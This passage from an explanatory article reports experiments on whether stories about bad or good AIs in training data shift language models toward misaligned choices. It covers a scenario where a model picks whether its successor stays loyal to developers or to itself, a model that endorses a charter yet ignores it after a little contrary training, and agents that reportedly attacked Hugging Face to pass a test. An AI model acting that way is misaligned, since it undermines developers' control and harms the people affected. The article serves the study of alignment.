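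The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with one acceptable answer and one misaligned answer. In one question, drawn from a passage in *AI 2027*, the model took the role of Agent-4 and had to choose whether to make its successor loyal to the developers or to itself. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned answer.

| What the model read | Questions on topics in the invented documents | Other questions |
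|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Text about AI clearly affected the answers, but the extra stories about bad AIs did little harm. They raised the share of misaligned answers from 45% to 51% on the topics they covered and had no effect on the others. A model that guessed at random would give misaligned answers 50% of the time, so neither figure shows much of a preference for misbehaving. The improvement from removing text is also hard to interpret, because the filter removed general discussion of AI as well as villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

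The benefit of the good stories lasted through later training. After all four models received the same further training as assistants and were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the misaligned answer 34% of the time, and the one trained on stories about well-behaved AIs chose it 9% of the time. The model trained on extra bad stories also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and his co-authors suggest that bad behaviour may be easier to train away when a model has already learned to recognise it. But bad stories added near the end of the initial training did cause a lasting increase in misaligned answers. The later training in this study was also simpler than what leading companies use, and it left out reinforcement learning, which now makes up much of those companies' later training.

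Anthropic did test reinforcement learning, in which a model earns rewards for good answers, on one of its smaller models, and the improvements lasted. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got less encouraging results with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a job in which a model chooses ships for trading voyages and had it read 190 million tokens about a charter of fair rules. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

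The researchers then repeated the training with just 164 of the examples changed to favour profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before. If so little contrary training can override what a model has read, it could probably override stories about evil AIs too. But for the same reason, developers can't rely on stories about good AIs to keep a model safe. The experiment tested trading rules rather than rebellion, and the companies' own methods may work better.

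AI systems can also misbehave without being influenced by fiction. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to pass a test, and training that rewards passing tests is enough to explain their behavior.

So far these experiments give novelists and forecasters little reason to stop writing. Tice and his co-authors got much better results by adding good examples than by removing text about AI, and many of their good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful choice and rejects it. Developers choose their models' training data, so they can add such examples themselves. If everyone stopped writing about takeovers, more than a century of stories about rebellious robots would still exist, and people would hear fewer warnings if the danger turned out to be real.
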